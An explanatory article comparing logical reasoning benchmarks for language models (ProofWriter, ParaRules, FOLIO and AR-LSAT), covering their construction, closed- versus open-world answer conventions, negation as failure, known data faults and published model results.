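# Logical and deductive reasoning benchmarks for language models: ProofWriter, FOLIO, AR-LSAT and ParaRules compared

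## What does a deductive reasoning benchmark test, and what fixes the right answer?

A deductive reasoning benchmark is a set of problems that tests whether a language model can work out what follows from given statements. Each problem has *premises*, which the model must take as true, and usually a *conclusion*, whose truth it must judge. The model's score is the share of its answers that match the *answer key*, the list of correct answers. Researchers often report scores on several such benchmarks together, including ProofWriter, ParaRules, FOLIO and AR-LSAT, although the problems differ in length, wording and the logic behind them.

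A deductive reasoning benchmark tests whether a model can tell if premises *entail* a conclusion, meaning that no possible situation makes all the premises true and the conclusion false. The premises don't have to be true in the real world. If a problem states that plastic is a metal and that all metals conduct electricity, then "plastic conducts electricity" follows, and a model that rejects that conclusion has answered incorrectly.

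Ordinary reading is looser than strict deduction. *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020) gives the example of a reader who learns that buildings have roofs and concludes that a certain house has one, although no premise states that houses are buildings. Most people would accept this inference, but it is not a valid deduction without the missing premise.

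### A worked example

Clark and colleagues trained a model called RuleTaker on small *theories*. A theory is the full set of facts and rules that a question is about. Their opening example has four rules and ten facts about four people. The two facts about Bob are that he is big and that he is round. The rules are that big people are rough, anyone young and round is kind, anyone round and big is blue, and all rough people are green.

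Is Bob green? No fact settles it directly, but two rules do when chained together:

1. Bob is big, and big people are rough, so Bob is rough.
2. Bob is rough, and all rough people are green, so Bob is green.

*Proof depth* is the number of chained rule applications in the shortest proof, so "Bob is green" has depth 2, and "Bob is big" has depth 0 because the theory states it as a fact. Charlie, another person in the theory, is also big, and the same two rules would show that Charlie is green. But the theory also lists "Charlie is green" as a fact, so the shortest proof uses no rules and the depth is 0.

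The proof about Bob uses three of the fourteen premises. The other eleven are *distractors*, premises that the proof does not need. This proportion is fairly typical of the data. Clark and colleagues report that a proof usually depends on one to six of roughly 15 to 20 sentences. A model has to find the relevant sentences as well as combine them.

The same problem can also take a form that leaves no room for interpretation. *First-order logic* is a formal language with predicates (such as "is big"), names for individuals, and the operators "and", "or", "not", "if", "for all" and "there exists". In that language the three useful premises become:

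- Big(bob)
- ∀x (Big(x) → Rough(x))
- ∀x (Rough(x) → Green(x))

The symbol ∀x means "for every x", and the arrow means "if … then". The conclusion is Green(bob). *Formalization* is the translation of a problem from ordinary language into a formal one. A *solver* is a program that derives consequences from formal statements by fixed rules, and it can solve this problem without processing any English.

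### One text, two right answers

A different conclusion, that Bob is kind, cannot be proved from the theory. Only one rule leads to kindness, and it applies to people who are both young and round. Bob is round, but no fact or rule establishes that he is young. That Bob is *not* kind cannot be proved either, because none of the fourteen premises contains a "not".

Logic alone does not determine what to call such a conclusion. That takes a convention about missing information, and two are in common use. Under the *closed-world assumption*, whatever cannot be proved is false. Under the *open-world assumption*, a conclusion is True if the premises prove it, False if they prove its opposite, and Unknown if they do neither. The two conventions agree about Bob's colour and disagree about Bob's kindness:

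| Conclusion | Closed-world answer | Open-world answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bob is green | True | True |
| Bob is not green | False | False |
| Bob is kind | False | Unknown |
| Bob is not kind | True | Unknown |

Clark and colleagues adopted the closed-world assumption, so their answer key marks "Bob is kind" as False. Other papers on the same kind of data can use different keys. Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020) released the problems in *ProofWriter* in both closed-world and open-world versions, and recomputed the answers for the open-world one. A model that answers "Unknown" about Bob is right on the open-world version and wrong on the closed-world version, even if its deductions are the same.

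The choice between the two conventions depends on whether the record is complete, and neither is more logical than the other. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) gives the example of a software service that may go live if it has passed its unit tests and has deployment approval. The record shows that it passed the tests but doesn't mention approval. If the record lists every approval ever granted, the service has none and may not go live. If the record is partial, we can't yet tell whether it may go live. The *local closed-world assumption* covers the mixed case, in which the record is complete for some predicates but not others.

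Models do not always follow the convention, even when the prompt states it. Belardinelli and colleagues wrote 320 scenarios and posed each one under all three assumptions, changing nothing else. In 192 of the scenarios, the right answer depends on the assumption. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 93.6% of all the questions correctly, but it got all three versions right in only 77.4% of those 192 scenarios. Llama 4 Scout did so in 18.2%. Many of the errors came under the local assumption. The questions are unlikely to have been unclear, since Llama 4 Maverick scored 99.3% on them. Models also made errors under the plain conventions, where accuracy across runs fell as low as 87.2% for the open world and 69.3% for the closed world.

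*LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) gives an older example of the same confusion within a single answer. Reasoning about whether platypuses are reptiles, GPT-4 wrote that the premises held no evidence for it, then concluded that the statement was false. That step would have been correct on a closed-world benchmark, but the problem came from FOLIO, which labels such statements Unknown. A wrong answer on one of these benchmarks can therefore come from a faulty deduction or from applying the wrong convention, and an accuracy figure does not separate the two.

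### Negation as failure

The closed-world assumption also affects the intermediate steps of a proof, because rules can have "not" in their conditions. *Negation as failure* means treating "not P" as established once every attempt to prove P has failed. Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, compare it with the presumption of innocence, under which a person is presumed innocent unless guilt is proved.

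The convention for negation can change the answer even for a statement that contains no "not". One of the examples in Tafjord and colleagues has the rule that anyone young and not kind is big. Suppose a theory contains this rule, Erin is young, and nothing proves that she is kind. With negation as failure, "Erin is not kind" counts as established, so the rule applies and Erin is big. In the open-world version, "not kind" needs its own proof. Without one, the rule does not apply, and "Erin is big" may well be Unknown.

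Negation as failure can produce results that clash with common sense. Given only the rule that a car without gas is not working, a system that uses negation as failure will conclude that the car is not working, because it cannot prove that the car has gas. Clark and colleagues give this example as a weakness of their approach. It also shows a formal difference from first-order logic. Adding the premise "the car has gas" removes the conclusion, whereas in first-order logic a new premise never removes a conclusion that already followed.

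Negation as failure can leave a theory without a single agreed reading. For example, if a theory has the rules "E holds if F does not" and "F holds if E does not", then either E or F can consistently hold alone, and logicians have several incompatible ways of deciding what follows. Clark and colleagues avoided the difficulty by discarding theories with loops of this kind. Bao and colleagues built a benchmark out of them, with 120 programs in its main test and four readings of "not". Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every question correctly when the prompt named the reading to use. Three open-weight models scored between 31% and 74%, depending on the model and the reading. The strongest models therefore no longer have trouble following a stated convention for "not", at least on programs of this size. When the prompt named no reading, the two frontier models gave the same answer as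 each other on all 120 items, which suggests that they use a default reading.

### Finding arrangements instead of a proof

AR-LSAT consists of logic puzzles from the American law school admission test. A typical puzzle describes some people and some positions, and lists rules about who can go where. The tasks discussed so far concern one conclusion at a time, but here the task is to find which arrangements satisfy all the rules at once. Computer scientists call this *constraint satisfaction*.

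In an example from Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *AR-LSAT*, seven directors, A to G, each serve on committee X or committee Y. There are five rules:

- If A is on X, B is on Y.
- If C is on X, D and E are on Y.
- F and G are on different committees.
- A and E are on different committees.
- If G is on X, so is B.

The question adds that D and F are both on X, and offers five options for what *could* be true.

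Since D is on X, C cannot be, so C is on Y. Since F is on X, G is on Y. Placing A, B and E requires two cases. If A is on X, then B and E are both on Y. If A is on Y, then E is on X and B can go on either committee. Three of the 32 ways of placing the other five directors therefore satisfy the rules. In one of them, C and E are both on Y, which is the correct option. The other four options each break a rule.

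"Could be true" means true in at least one surviving arrangement. Other questions in the test use "must be true", which means true in all of them, or entailed. In this puzzle, "C is on Y" must be true, while "C and E are both on Y" only could be. Under the open-world labels, a conclusion is likewise Unknown when it could be true and could also be false. These logical notions are closely related, but the problems require different kinds of work. Finding Bob's colour takes a short chain of steps in one direction, whereas the committee puzzle requires trying cases and eliminating them.

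### Two ways of attempting the problems

Most published comparisons involve two families of methods. In *chain-of-thought*, the model does the deduction itself, writing out its reasoning steps before it answers. In a *solver-assisted method*, the model only translates the problem into formulas, and a solver does the deduction. Olausson and colleagues used Prover9, a theorem prover for first-order logic. *LOGIC-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) matched the solver to each benchmark: Pyke, which chains rules together, for ProofWriter; Prover9 for FOLIO; and Z3, which checks whether a set of constraints has a solution, for AR-LSAT. A chain of thought can contain an invalid step, while a solver avoids that error but works only from the formulas it receives. In one case from Olausson and colleagues, a rule about what a *person* gains from reading a book did not apply to Harry because the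 formulas left out the obvious fact that Harry is a person.

### The four benchmarks side by side

The
 benchmarks also differ in how their answers were determined. For ProofWriter, a program generated logical statements, computed what follows from them, and then put them into English. ParaRules started the same way, but crowdworkers then reworded the sentences. For *FOLIO* (Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2022), annotators wrote the sentences, gave each conclusion a truth value, and translated the sentences into logical formulas. An inference engine then checked that the truth values agree with the formulas. This check is reliable only if each formula matches its sentence, and *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports formulas that do not. AR-LSAT takes its questions from real exams and has no accompanying formulas.

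Tafjord and colleagues used the name ProofWriter for both a set of problems and the model they introduced with it, which outputs an answer and a proof. A score "on ProofWriter" refers to the problems.

The *chance level* in the table is the expected accuracy of guessing uniformly among the answer options. Premise counts are the hardest column to compare across benchmarks, because one ParaRules sentence can combine several facts, and an AR-LSAT puzzle gives information in its opening description as well as in its rules.

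| | ProofWriter | ParaRules | FOLIO | AR-LSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the text | Program, using sentence templates | Crowdworkers' rewording of program-generated sentences | Students and researchers with training in logic, partly from templates | Law school admission tests, 1991–2016 |
| Number of questions | About 100,000 in each of five sets, which differ in maximum proof depth | 40,022, about 2,403 theories | 1,430 or 1,435 (the FOLIO paper gives both), about 487 sets of premises | 2,046 |
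| Typical number of premises | 18.8 on average in the open-world sample of Olausson and colleagues | No published average; the printed example has 3 descriptions of people and 4 rules | About 4.9 per set | No published average; 3 to 5 rules in the printed examples |
| Answers offered | True, False (closed world); True, False, Unknown (open world) | True, False (closed world); True, False, Unknown (open world) | True, False, Unknown | Five options, one correct |
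| Chance level | 50% or 33.3% | 50% or 33.3% | 33.3% | 20% |
| Underlying logic | If–then rules, with negation in some theories | If–then rules without negation | First-order logic | Constraint satisfaction |

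## What does ProofWriter test?

ProofWriter tests whether a model can apply short if–then rules to a small set of facts, several times in a row, and whether it can recognize when a statement can't be derived from them. A program generated every sentence, so the English is simple and often odd ("The rabbit eats the bald eagle"), and general knowledge doesn't help answer the questions. The program's design comes from RuleTaker, the original dataset built by Clark and colleagues. Tafjord and colleagues later repaired that data, added an open-world version and attached proofs.

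### How the program writes a problem

The generator works in logic and produces English only at the end:

1. It draws a random theory with 1 to 16 facts and 1 to 9 rules.
2. It applies the rules to the facts, adds each new conclusion to the facts, and repeats until nothing new follows. This is *exhaustive forward inference*. It always comes to an end, because a theory this small has fewer than 100 possible facts.
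3. It checks how many chained rule applications the deepest conclusion needs, and discards the theory if that falls short of a target depth.
4. It picks questions at every depth from 0 up to the target.
5. It turns the facts, rules and questions into English with templates.

ProofWriter has two types of theory. Attribute theories describe people with adjectives, as in "Bob is big". Relation theories describe animals and add verbs such as "chases", "eats" and "visits". For each type, half the questions come from theories with negation. In one relation theory from Clark and colleagues, the rabbit eats the bald eagle, anyone who eats the bald eagle but not the rabbit is furry, and anyone furry likes the cat. Nothing proves that the rabbit eats itself, so under the closed-world assumption the rabbit is furry and likes the cat.

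Each rule has one or two conditions and a single conclusion. Most rules use "someone" or "something" as a variable, and the rest name specific individuals instead. No rule has more than one variable, so the generator can produce "If someone is young and round then they are kind", but not "If one animal chases a second and the second chases a third, then the first chases the third". Clark and colleagues left out multi-variable rules because they are hard to phrase fluently in English.

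The generator chooses questions so that True and False are equally common answers and the word "not" alone doesn't indicate which is correct. At each depth, it uses one statement it has proved as a question with the answer True, and negates a conclusion of the same depth to make a question with the answer False. It then takes an equal number of statements that have no proof. It leaves half of these unchanged, with the answer False, and adds "not" to the other half, with the answer True.

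### Three faults in the original data

Clark and colleagues meant their theories to follow Datalog, a language of if–then rules for querying databases. Some of the theories with negation broke its restrictions, in three ways:

- Some theories stated negated facts, such as "Bob is not red", or had rules with negated conclusions. The closed-world assumption makes such statements redundant, and Datalog does not allow them.
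- Some rules had a variable that appeared only in a negated condition, as in "If someone is not blue then Bob is happy". Suppose that a theory mentions only Bob and Anne and that both are blue. Whether Bob is happy then depends on whether anyone else exists, which no fact or rule settles. The rule "If someone is young and not kind then they are big" avoids the problem, because "young" first picks out the people to check.
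- A few theories had the loops through "not" that Clark and colleagues meant to discard. An example would be a theory in which Bob is round, round people who are not kind are nice, and round people who are not nice are kind. A theory is *stratified* if one can sort its predicates into layers so that each "not" refers only to a lower layer, which inference has already settled. A bug in the program that checked for this let some unstratified theories through.

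Tafjord and colleagues generated new closed-world theories without these faults, keeping the same distribution of sizes. The faults were occasional, and separate evidence supports the rest of the original answer key. The Allen Institute for AI's *ruletaker*, a later Python rewrite of the generator, replaces the original inference program with a solver called Problog. Problog gives the same answers as the original program except on the unstratified theories, where it stops with an error.

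### The open-world version

In the open-world version, negated facts and negated conclusions are no longer redundant. Without the statement "Bob is not red", the lack of a proof that Bob is red would only make the answer Unknown. Tafjord and colleagues kept such statements and regenerated the theories with negation. Because the two versions differ in some of their theories as well as in their labels, a gap between a model's scores on them may not be due to the convention alone.

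The open-world labels also differ from first-order logic in one way. Tafjord and colleagues count a fact as true only if the theory states it or if it is the conclusion of a rule whose conditions are true. Suppose a theory states that big people are rough and that Bob is not rough. In first-order logic it follows that Bob is not big, because otherwise he would be rough. In ProofWriter the label is Unknown, because no rule has "not big" as its conclusion. A first-order solver such as Prover9, given a perfect translation, would prove that Bob is not big and would be marked wrong.

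The answers are also no longer balanced between questions with and without "not". If a theory contains no negation, its premises can never prove a negated statement, so a question without "not" is never False and a question with "not" is never True. In roughly half of the data, a model can therefore rule out one of the three answers by checking whether the question contains "not".

### What the D5 set contains

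ProofWriter comes as five sets, called D0, D1, D2, D3 and D5. The number is the greatest proof depth among the questions, so D5 holds questions of every depth from 0 to 5. These are the closed-world figures from Tafjord and colleagues, with the number of questions per theory worked out from them:

| Set | Theories | Questions | Questions per theory | Average number of conclusions that follow from a theory |
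|---|---|---|---|---|
| D0 | 27,020 | 100,002 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| D1 | 12,965 | 100,012 | 7.7 | 1.9 |
| D2 | 9,138 | 100,014 | 10.9 | 3.3 |
| D3 | 7,067 | 100,024 | 14.2 | 5.1 |
| D5 | 4,935 | 100,030 | 20.3 | 9.8 |

The D5 test set has about 2,000 questions at each depth from 0 to 5 and about 8,000 that have no proof. Only one question in ten needs a proof of depth 5, so a model that got all of those wrong could still score 90%. Some theories in D5 have conclusions as deep as 10, but none of the true-or-false questions test them.

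Depth figures from different papers may not match because the papers count depth in two ways. Clark and colleagues gave unprovable statements a depth too, based on how far the proof search gets before it fails. By their count, 6,299 of the D5 test questions have depth 0. Tafjord and colleagues mostly put unprovable questions in a separate group, which leaves about 2,000 at depth 0.

D5 has 100,030 closed-world questions about 4,935 theories and 100,030 open-world questions about 4,752. A fifth of the data is for testing, and no theory appears in both the training and the test data, so the roughly 20,000 test questions in each version come from about 1,000 theories. A model that misreads one rule may get several questions wrong, so a margin of error that treats the questions as independent will probably be too narrow.

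### Proving that Charlie is quiet

Tafjord and colleagues illustrate their proofs with a theory that includes these premises:

- Charlie is big.
- Charlie is blue.
- If someone is blue then they are kind.
- Kind people are young.
- If someone is big and young then they are quiet.
- If someone is young and not kind then they are big.

Is Charlie quiet? The proof has three steps:

1. Charlie is blue, and blue people are kind, so Charlie is kind.
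2. Charlie is kind, and kind people are young, so Charlie is young.
3. Charlie is big and young, and people who are both are quiet, so Charlie is quiet.

The proof depth is 3. The last step combines a fact from the theory with one from step 2, so the proof is a small tree rather than a single chain. The rule about people who are young and not kind is a distractor. It mentions two of the relevant properties but doesn't apply to Charlie, because he is kind.

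The data record this proof as a line of labels for the facts and rules, followed by the intermediate conclusions in English. Each provable question comes with all of its possible proofs. Some D5 questions have more than 3,000, since one conclusion may have several derivations and each of those may branch again. With the full list, researchers can accept any correct proof when they score a model, and they can determine the proof depth, which depends on the shortest proof.

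The annotations support two tasks besides answering questions. One is listing everything that follows from a theory. The other is *abduction*, which here means finding a single missing fact that would make a conclusion provable. On the page that accompanies the data, Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020) give a theory in which big things chase the dog. The theory doesn't prove that the dog chases itself, but it would if the fact "The dog is big" were added.

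### What the early models learned

The first results, from 2020, came from models that researchers trained on this very kind of data. Clark and colleagues trained copies of RoBERTa, an earlier language model, on questions up to a given depth and tested all of them on questions up to depth 5. Guessing would score 50%. Accuracy was as follows, in percent:

| Depth of training questions | Test depth 0 | Test depth 2 | Test depth 3 | Test depth 4 | Test depth 5 |
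|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 only | 100 | 34.3 | 20.4 | 10.2 | 11.2 |
| Up to 1 | 100 | 36.8 | 23.1 | 11.4 | 12.3 |
| Up to 2 | 100 | 98.8 | 71.1 | 43.4 | 37.2 |
| Up to 3 | 100 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 98.8 | 97.6 |
| Up to 5 | 100 | 98.4 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.8 |

Training up to depth 3 was the minimum needed to handle depth-5 questions. The model trained only on depth-0 questions scored far below 50% on deeper ones because it learned to answer False to anything the theory did not state, and most of the deeper questions ask about statements that are provably true.

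Knowing English helped the models, although the task hardly seems to require it. When Clark and colleagues replaced every word in the data with a random one, making the sentences ungrammatical, a newly trained model scored 83.3%, down from 99.3%. They left open whether their models were "actually 'reasoning'" and claimed only that the models reproduced a formal reasoner's answers.

Checking proofs is a stricter test than checking answers alone. *PRover* (2020) introduced a model that answers a question and also selects the facts and rules for a proof, along with the links between them. When Tafjord and colleagues compared it with their own system, PRover answered 99.3% of the depth-5 questions correctly, but only 65.1% of its proofs were correct. A proof with even one wrong link received no credit.

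Tafjord and colleagues tried two ways of producing proofs, both using the language model T5. The *all-at-once* model generates the answer and the whole proof together. The *iterative* model derives one conclusion at a time, adding each to the theory before deriving the next, until it finds nothing more to add. A simple program then looks for the question among the conclusions and assembles the proof from the recorded steps.

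The iterative model trained only on sets up to depth 3. On closed-world questions of depth 5, it got 87.8% of the proofs right, close to the 89.3% of an all-at-once model trained up to depth 5. An all-at-once model trained only up to depth 3 got 27.4% right. On open-world questions of depth 5, the iterative model got 86.4% right, while the all-at-once model got 91.4% after training up to depth 5 and 35.1% after training up to depth 3. Although a five-step proof is longer than any the iterative model trained on, each step is similar to those in its training data. The iterative method is slow because it derives everything that follows from the theory before it processes the question. The growing theory can also exceed the model's input limit.

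An overall score hides most of this. The all-at-once model trained up to depth 3 answered 72.9% of closed-world depth-5 questions correctly, but 96.6% of the whole D5 test set. Answer accuracy and proof accuracy can also move in opposite directions. A smaller version of the model, with 770 million parameters instead of 11 billion, answered more of the depth-5 questions correctly (92.3%) but got fewer of the proofs right (12.4%), so its written proofs did not capture how it reached its answers.

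ProofWriter's questions stop at depth 5, which is shallow by the standards of 2026. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested eight models on true-or-false deductions up to depth 22. Most declined sharply only after depth 10. Claude Opus 4.7 stayed accurate through depth 12 but was near chance by depth 22, while GPT-5.5 stayed accurate until depth 16. Input length probably did not cause the decline, since the problems were well within the models' limits.

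### Birds and circuits

A model trained on one generator's output may learn patterns specific to that generator. To check for this, Clark and colleagues added the handwritten Birds-Electricity problems, which are used only for testing. The birds problem is a classic logic textbook example of rules with exceptions. Birds can fly unless they are abnormal, and ostriches and wounded birds are abnormal. Arthur is an unwounded bird, so he can fly, but Colin is a wounded bird, so he can't. The electricity problems describe simple circuits, with 5 to 12 general rules about switches, batteries and bulbs.

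The models did well on the bird problems, but on the largest circuit problem the model trained up to depth 5 scored 76.7%, while the one trained only up to depth 1 scored 97.5%. Clark and colleagues traced nearly all the failures to rules whose conclusion is about something the conditions don't mention. An example is the rule that if a circuit is powered and complete and a wire is conducting, then a current runs through the circuit. Its conclusion is about the current, which doesn't appear in the conditions. The random generator rarely produces such rules, so the models had trained on very few of them.

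Tafjord and colleagues later reported 97.0% on Birds-Electricity for the iterative model, against 85.5% for the all-at-once model and 86.5% for PRover. These scores may overstate how well working step by step carries over to new material, for two reasons. First, the iterative model was trained up to depth 3 and the other two up to depth 5, and in the earlier experiment, shallower training alone had helped on the largest circuit problem. Second, that problem supplies 4,224 of the 5,270 questions, and a model can do well on it without any deduction. The RoBERTa model that could only look up stated facts scored 91.9% on it.

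People also reworded some of the generator's theories, and those became ParaRules.

### Logic that the rules leave out

*Logical Negation Augmenting and Debiasing for Prompt-based Methods* (2024) describes RuleTaker as covering one combination from first-order logic, in which conditions joined by "and" imply a conclusion, with negation allowed. ProofWriter inherits this limit, so it doesn't cover several common forms of statement.

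No rule in ProofWriter can conclude that one thing *or* another is true. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) gives an example of a rule that does: if Alice is a pet, she is a cat or a dog. To use such a rule, a model has to keep both possibilities open until another premise eliminates one, or show that the conclusion holds either way. The forward inference behind ProofWriter never requires this, because each rule application adds one definite fact.

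ProofWriter also has no existential statements, such as "Someone in the building is kind", because every fact names the individual it is about. It has no nested quantifiers either. "Every dog chases some cat" places a "there exists" inside a "for all", which takes two variables. The limit of one variable also excludes most rules about family relationships, such as the rule that a father's father is a grandfather, which Clark and colleagues mention. They list statements such as "A country has exactly one capital" as a further extension.

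The rule language can nevertheless express much harder problems than ProofWriter's random theories contain. *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* (2021) shows that it can encode any problem in 3SAT, a standard family of hard puzzles about whether a list of three-part "or" statements can all be true together. For example, in ordinary logic, "If Bob is not red and not blue then Bob is green" means the same as "Bob is red, blue or green". ProofWriter's questions are much easier because they only require applying the rules forwards, not checking whether the rules can all be true at once, and because the rules are drawn at random.

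## What changes when the rules are paraphrased?

ProofWriter's sentences come from a few templates, so a model can do well on it without handling the varied ways people phrase things. ParaRules uses the same kind of logic in sentences that crowdworkers reworded. Clark and colleagues built it in 2020 to test whether their models could handle more natural English, and Tafjord and colleagues later included it in the ProofWriter data. It has 40,022 questions about 2,403 theories.

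### How crowdworkers reworded the theories

Clark and colleagues generated 10,000 new theories in template English. They used only attribute theories without negation, so ParaRules has no relations such as "chases" and no rules about what someone is not. They split each theory into single rules and *fact groups*, each containing all the facts about one person. Crowdworkers then reworded each piece as creatively as they liked. For example, a fact group in which Alan is blue, rough and young became "Alan is on the young side, but rough. He often feels rather blue."

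A program rejected any rewording that left out one of the original attributes or added a new one. Clark and colleagues then replaced the names in the fact groups with blanks, so the same description could fit anyone. To build a ParaRules theory, they drew fact groups and rules at random, filled in names, and computed the consequences from the logic behind the sentences. They discarded theories that contained a contradiction or had no conclusion of depth 3 or more. The training and test data use separate pools of rewordings, so memorizing the training sentences doesn't help on the test.

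One of the printed theories describes a man called Alan, "who is round, red, kind, and also green". Four of its rules chain together:

1. "A kind person will certainly be young", so Alan is young.
2. Young, kind people "have a habit of being nice", so Alan is nice.
3. A nice person who is red and green is also big, so Alan is big.
4. Any big, kind person who turns red is cold to the touch, so Alan is cold.

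"Alan is nice" therefore has depth 2, and "Alan is cold" has depth 4.

The paraphrasing is limited. In the printed examples, the questions are still in template English and the attribute words are unchanged, so a kind person is always "kind" and never "considerate". Since there is also no negation, a model could probably decode most fact groups from the attribute words alone. For a rule, it would also have to work out which attribute is the conclusion.

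### The first results

In 2020, Clark and colleagues took the RoBERTa model that they had trained on template English up to depth 5 and tested it on ParaRules with no further training. Its accuracy fell from 99.2% on the D5 test set to 66.6%. They also trained a second model on template questions up to depth 3 together with the ParaRules training data. These are the results in percent, with question counts from Tafjord and colleagues:

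| Proof depth | ParaRules test questions | First model on template English (D5) | First model on ParaRules | Second model on ParaRules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,968 | 100 | 85.8 | 99.8 |
| 1 | 2,406 | 98.4 | 73.6 | 99.3 |
| 2 | 1,443 | 98.4 | 48.6 | 98.2 |
| 3 | 1,036 | 98.8 | 26.6 | 96.7 |
| 4 | 142 | 99.2 | 25.4 | 90.1 |
| All | 8,008 | 99.2 | 66.6 | 98.8 |

At depths 3 and 4, the first model did much worse than the 50% expected from guessing, probably because most deep questions are about provable statements and, like the model trained only on depth-0 questions, it misses the proofs. If it misses the proof that Alan is cold, it will wrongly answer False to "Alan is cold" and True to "Alan is not cold". One misread sentence can break a proof, and a proof of depth 4 needs at least four rules and a fact. If a model read each of those five sentences correctly three times out of four,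 independently, it would get all five right only about 24% of the time.

The overall score of 66.6% also depends on the mix of question depths. Two thirds of the ParaRules test questions have depth 0 or 1, compared with about half of those in D5. If ParaRules had the same mix of depths 0 to 4 as D5, the first model's score would be about 62%.

Training on paraphrases nearly closed the gap, and the second model scored 98.8% on rewordings it had never seen. After similar training, the all-at-once model of Tafjord and colleagues answered 99.1% of the questions correctly and got 98.5% of the proofs right. At depth 4 it got 83.1% of the proofs right, but that figure is based on only 142 questions.

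Models that work step by step still needed such training. *FaiRR* (2022) reports that the iterative ProofWriter model, which had done well at unfamiliar depths, scored only 62.1% on ParaRules after training on template English. The paper's own model did about as badly at first, but reached reasonable accuracy after a tenth of the ParaRules training data was added. This suggests that the models did badly mostly because they had not seen such phrasing in training.

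### Did the wording cause the drop?

The ParaRules theories differ from the D5 theories in more than wording, and those other differences could also affect accuracy. The fall from 99.2% to 66.6% therefore may not be due to paraphrasing alone.

The logic itself differs, since the generator for D5 gives each rule one or two conditions, whereas the rules that make Alan big and cold have three each. Changes in structure alone can lower the accuracy of a model of this kind. For example, the same model scored only 76.7% on the largest of the handwritten circuit problems, which are in plain English. D5 also has one fact per sentence, while a single ParaRules sentence can contain five, which the model has to separate before it can use them. Finally, some rewordings do not mean quite the same as the original.

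Other differences should have made ParaRules easier, since it has no negation or relations and its proofs are generally shallower. The lack of negation made little difference to this model, which scored 99.4% on the half of D5 without negation.

The depth-0 results are the best evidence that the sentences themselves caused some of the errors. Accuracy fell from 100% to 85.8% on these questions, although they need no successful chain of rules and so unfamiliar rule structures should matter little. The likely causes are the wording, the packing of several facts into one sentence, and changes of meaning. The results don't show how much each contributed, and they show even less about the much larger drops at depths 3 and 4.

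A *matched-pair design* would isolate the effect of the wording. Each theory would appear in two versions with the same facts, rules and questions, one in template English and the other reworded. Someone who had not seen the original would first check the reworded version's meaning, for instance by translating it back into logic. Clark and colleagues had most of what they needed for this, because they recorded the logic behind every rewording. They could have turned each ParaRules theory back into template English and tested the first model on that. A third version, with sentences such as "Alan is blue, rough and young", would show how much of the drop comes from merging facts.

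The analysis of such an experiment is simple. Suppose there are *n* pairs of questions. Let *b* be the number that a model gets right only in template English, and *c* the number it gets right only in the reworded version. The change in accuracy due to rewording is then

(*c* − *b*) / *n*.

If *n* is 1,000, *b* is 150 and *c* is 30, rewording lowers accuracy by 12 percentage points. Reporting *b* and *c* separately is also useful. If both were 100, accuracy would be the same on the two versions, even though rewording had changed whether the model was right on a fifth of the questions.

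### When a rewording changes the meaning

Kazemi, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *LAMBADA*, checked the first 500 test questions of ParaRules by hand before using them. They found that some rewordings had changed the logic, and repaired them. Their examples fall into four groups:

| Original | Rewording | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Cold, nice people are red. | "Some cold people can be nice at times, and red …" | "Nice" is no longer a condition, and the rule covers only some people |
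| A rule for people who are green, red and rough | "If someone is green and naive …" | There is an extra condition, "naive" |
| Rough, young, green people are very round. | "Tom is a rough, young person to know …" | A general rule is now about one person |
| Dave is … | "He is …" | The sentence no longer identifies Dave |

The automatic check was poorly suited to finding such errors because it tested only which attributes a rewording mentioned. The first rewording in the table mentions cold, nice and red, as required. The check probably missed "naive" because the word is not one of the generator's attributes.

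In first-order logic, the original version of that first rule is ∀x (Cold(x) ∧ Nice(x) → Red(x)), where ∧ means "and". It implies that anyone who is cold and nice must be red, whereas the rewording implies nothing about any particular person. The answer key is still based on the original rule, so a model can be marked wrong for an answer that correctly follows from the rewording.

Other rewordings are looser but not plainly wrong. "He often feels rather blue" would normally mean that Alan is sad, but the answer key treats blue as the same attribute throughout. In another theory, Charlie has green teeth, which counts as Charlie being green. Clark and colleagues conceded that this is not a valid deduction but considered tolerance of loose phrasing desirable.

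That makes the 98.8% harder to interpret. A model trained on ParaRules can learn to label a person green whenever "green" appears near their name, which works on this benchmark but is a poor way to read in general. It is unknown how much changes of meaning contributed to the original drop. Kazemi and colleagues describe the problems as minor and don't report how many of the 500 questions they had to fix.

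### Prompted models on ParaRules

Kazemi and colleagues gave PaLM 540B, a large Google model from 2022, a few worked examples in the prompt instead of training a model on the task. Their method, LAMBADA, uses *backward chaining*, which starts from the conclusion instead of the facts. To prove that Alan is nice, it looks for a rule that ends in "nice", then tries to prove each of that rule's conditions in the same way. A program controls the search, and the language model handles the individual steps, such as checking whether a fact settles a question.

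On the repaired ParaRules questions, LAMBADA's accuracy was 1.43 times that of chain-of-thought. Both methods used the same text, so this difference doesn't show how paraphrasing affects accuracy. The sample may also be less varied than it seems, because ParaRules has about 17 questions per theory. If the file groups questions by theory, the first 500 cover only about 30 theories.

This experiment used open-world labels. Checking a question for "not" rules out one of the three answers, as in the half of ProofWriter without negation. In ParaRules this works for every question, so a model that learns the pattern can guess correctly half the time instead of a third.

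A separate experiment by Kazemi and colleagues comes closer to a matched-pair design. They replaced the names, animals, adjectives and verbs in ProofWriter problems, so that a dog might become a bison. In another version, they replaced the rule templates, turning "[X] things are [Y]" into "It is a truth that [X] things are always [Y] as well". The logic stayed the same, and LAMBADA's accuracy hardly changed in either case. However, the new sentences still followed templates, and each word had only one replacement within a problem. People vary their wording more, and may call someone a student in one sentence and a pupil in the next.

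### Rewording by template: PARARULE-Plus

Human paraphrases are expensive, so researchers also tried to vary the wording automatically. Bao, Peng and colleagues (2022) introduced PARARULE-Plus in *Multi-Step Deductive Reasoning Over Natural Language* to correct the shortage of deep questions in the earlier data. It has nearly 400,000 questions, about 100,000 at each depth from 2 to 5, and a program wrote all of the text. *AbductionRules* (Young, Bao and colleagues, 2022) describes PARARULE-Plus as a compromise between template data and ParaRules, because the program phrases its rules with a variety of templates. The dataset also groups related attributes, so one character might be big and strong and another small and thin.

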